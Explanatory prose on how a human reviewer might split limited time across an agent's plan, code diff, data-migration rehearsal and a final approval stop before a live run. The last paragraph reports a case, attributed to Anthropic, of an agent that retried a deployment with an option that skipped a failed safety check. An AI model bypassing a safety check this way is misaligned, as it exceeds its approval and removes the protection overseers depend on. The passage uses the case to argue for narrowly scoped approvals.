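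For the new refund feature, 15 minutes is enough to compare a one-page plan with each requirement in the request and settle the open choices. The diff gets the most time, 25 minutes, because the reviewer can find the reversed approval rule, the wrong unit and the simultaneous refunds only by reading it or running the code. At the careful rate of 200 lines an hour, that covers only about 80 lines. If the feature runs to 1,000 lines, the reviewer will have time for only part of it and should start with the code that decides who can refund how much. They can then try the $20 and $600 refunds in a test account. They also need to decide whether to allow the first refund of real money, which is irreversible.

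The migration moves every payment record since 2019 into a new format, in the database that customers are using. The script may be short, so the diff takes less time to review than the plan. The plan has to cover what happens if the migration stops halfway, how the team would restore the old records, and how they would check the new ones. The reviewer then looks at a rehearsal on a copy of the data, comparing the number of records and the total value of payments before and after. Those totals may make it obvious that 200 of two million records have changed, even if the reviewer couldn't see the error in the script.

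The reviewer spends ten minutes at the stop before the live run, checking the exact command, which database it will change, and whether someone has tested the backup by restoring it. Approval should cover only that command. Anthropic describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check and which then retried with an option that skipped the check. If that happened during the migration, the reviewer would have to decide again on the second command, even though the plan had not changed.
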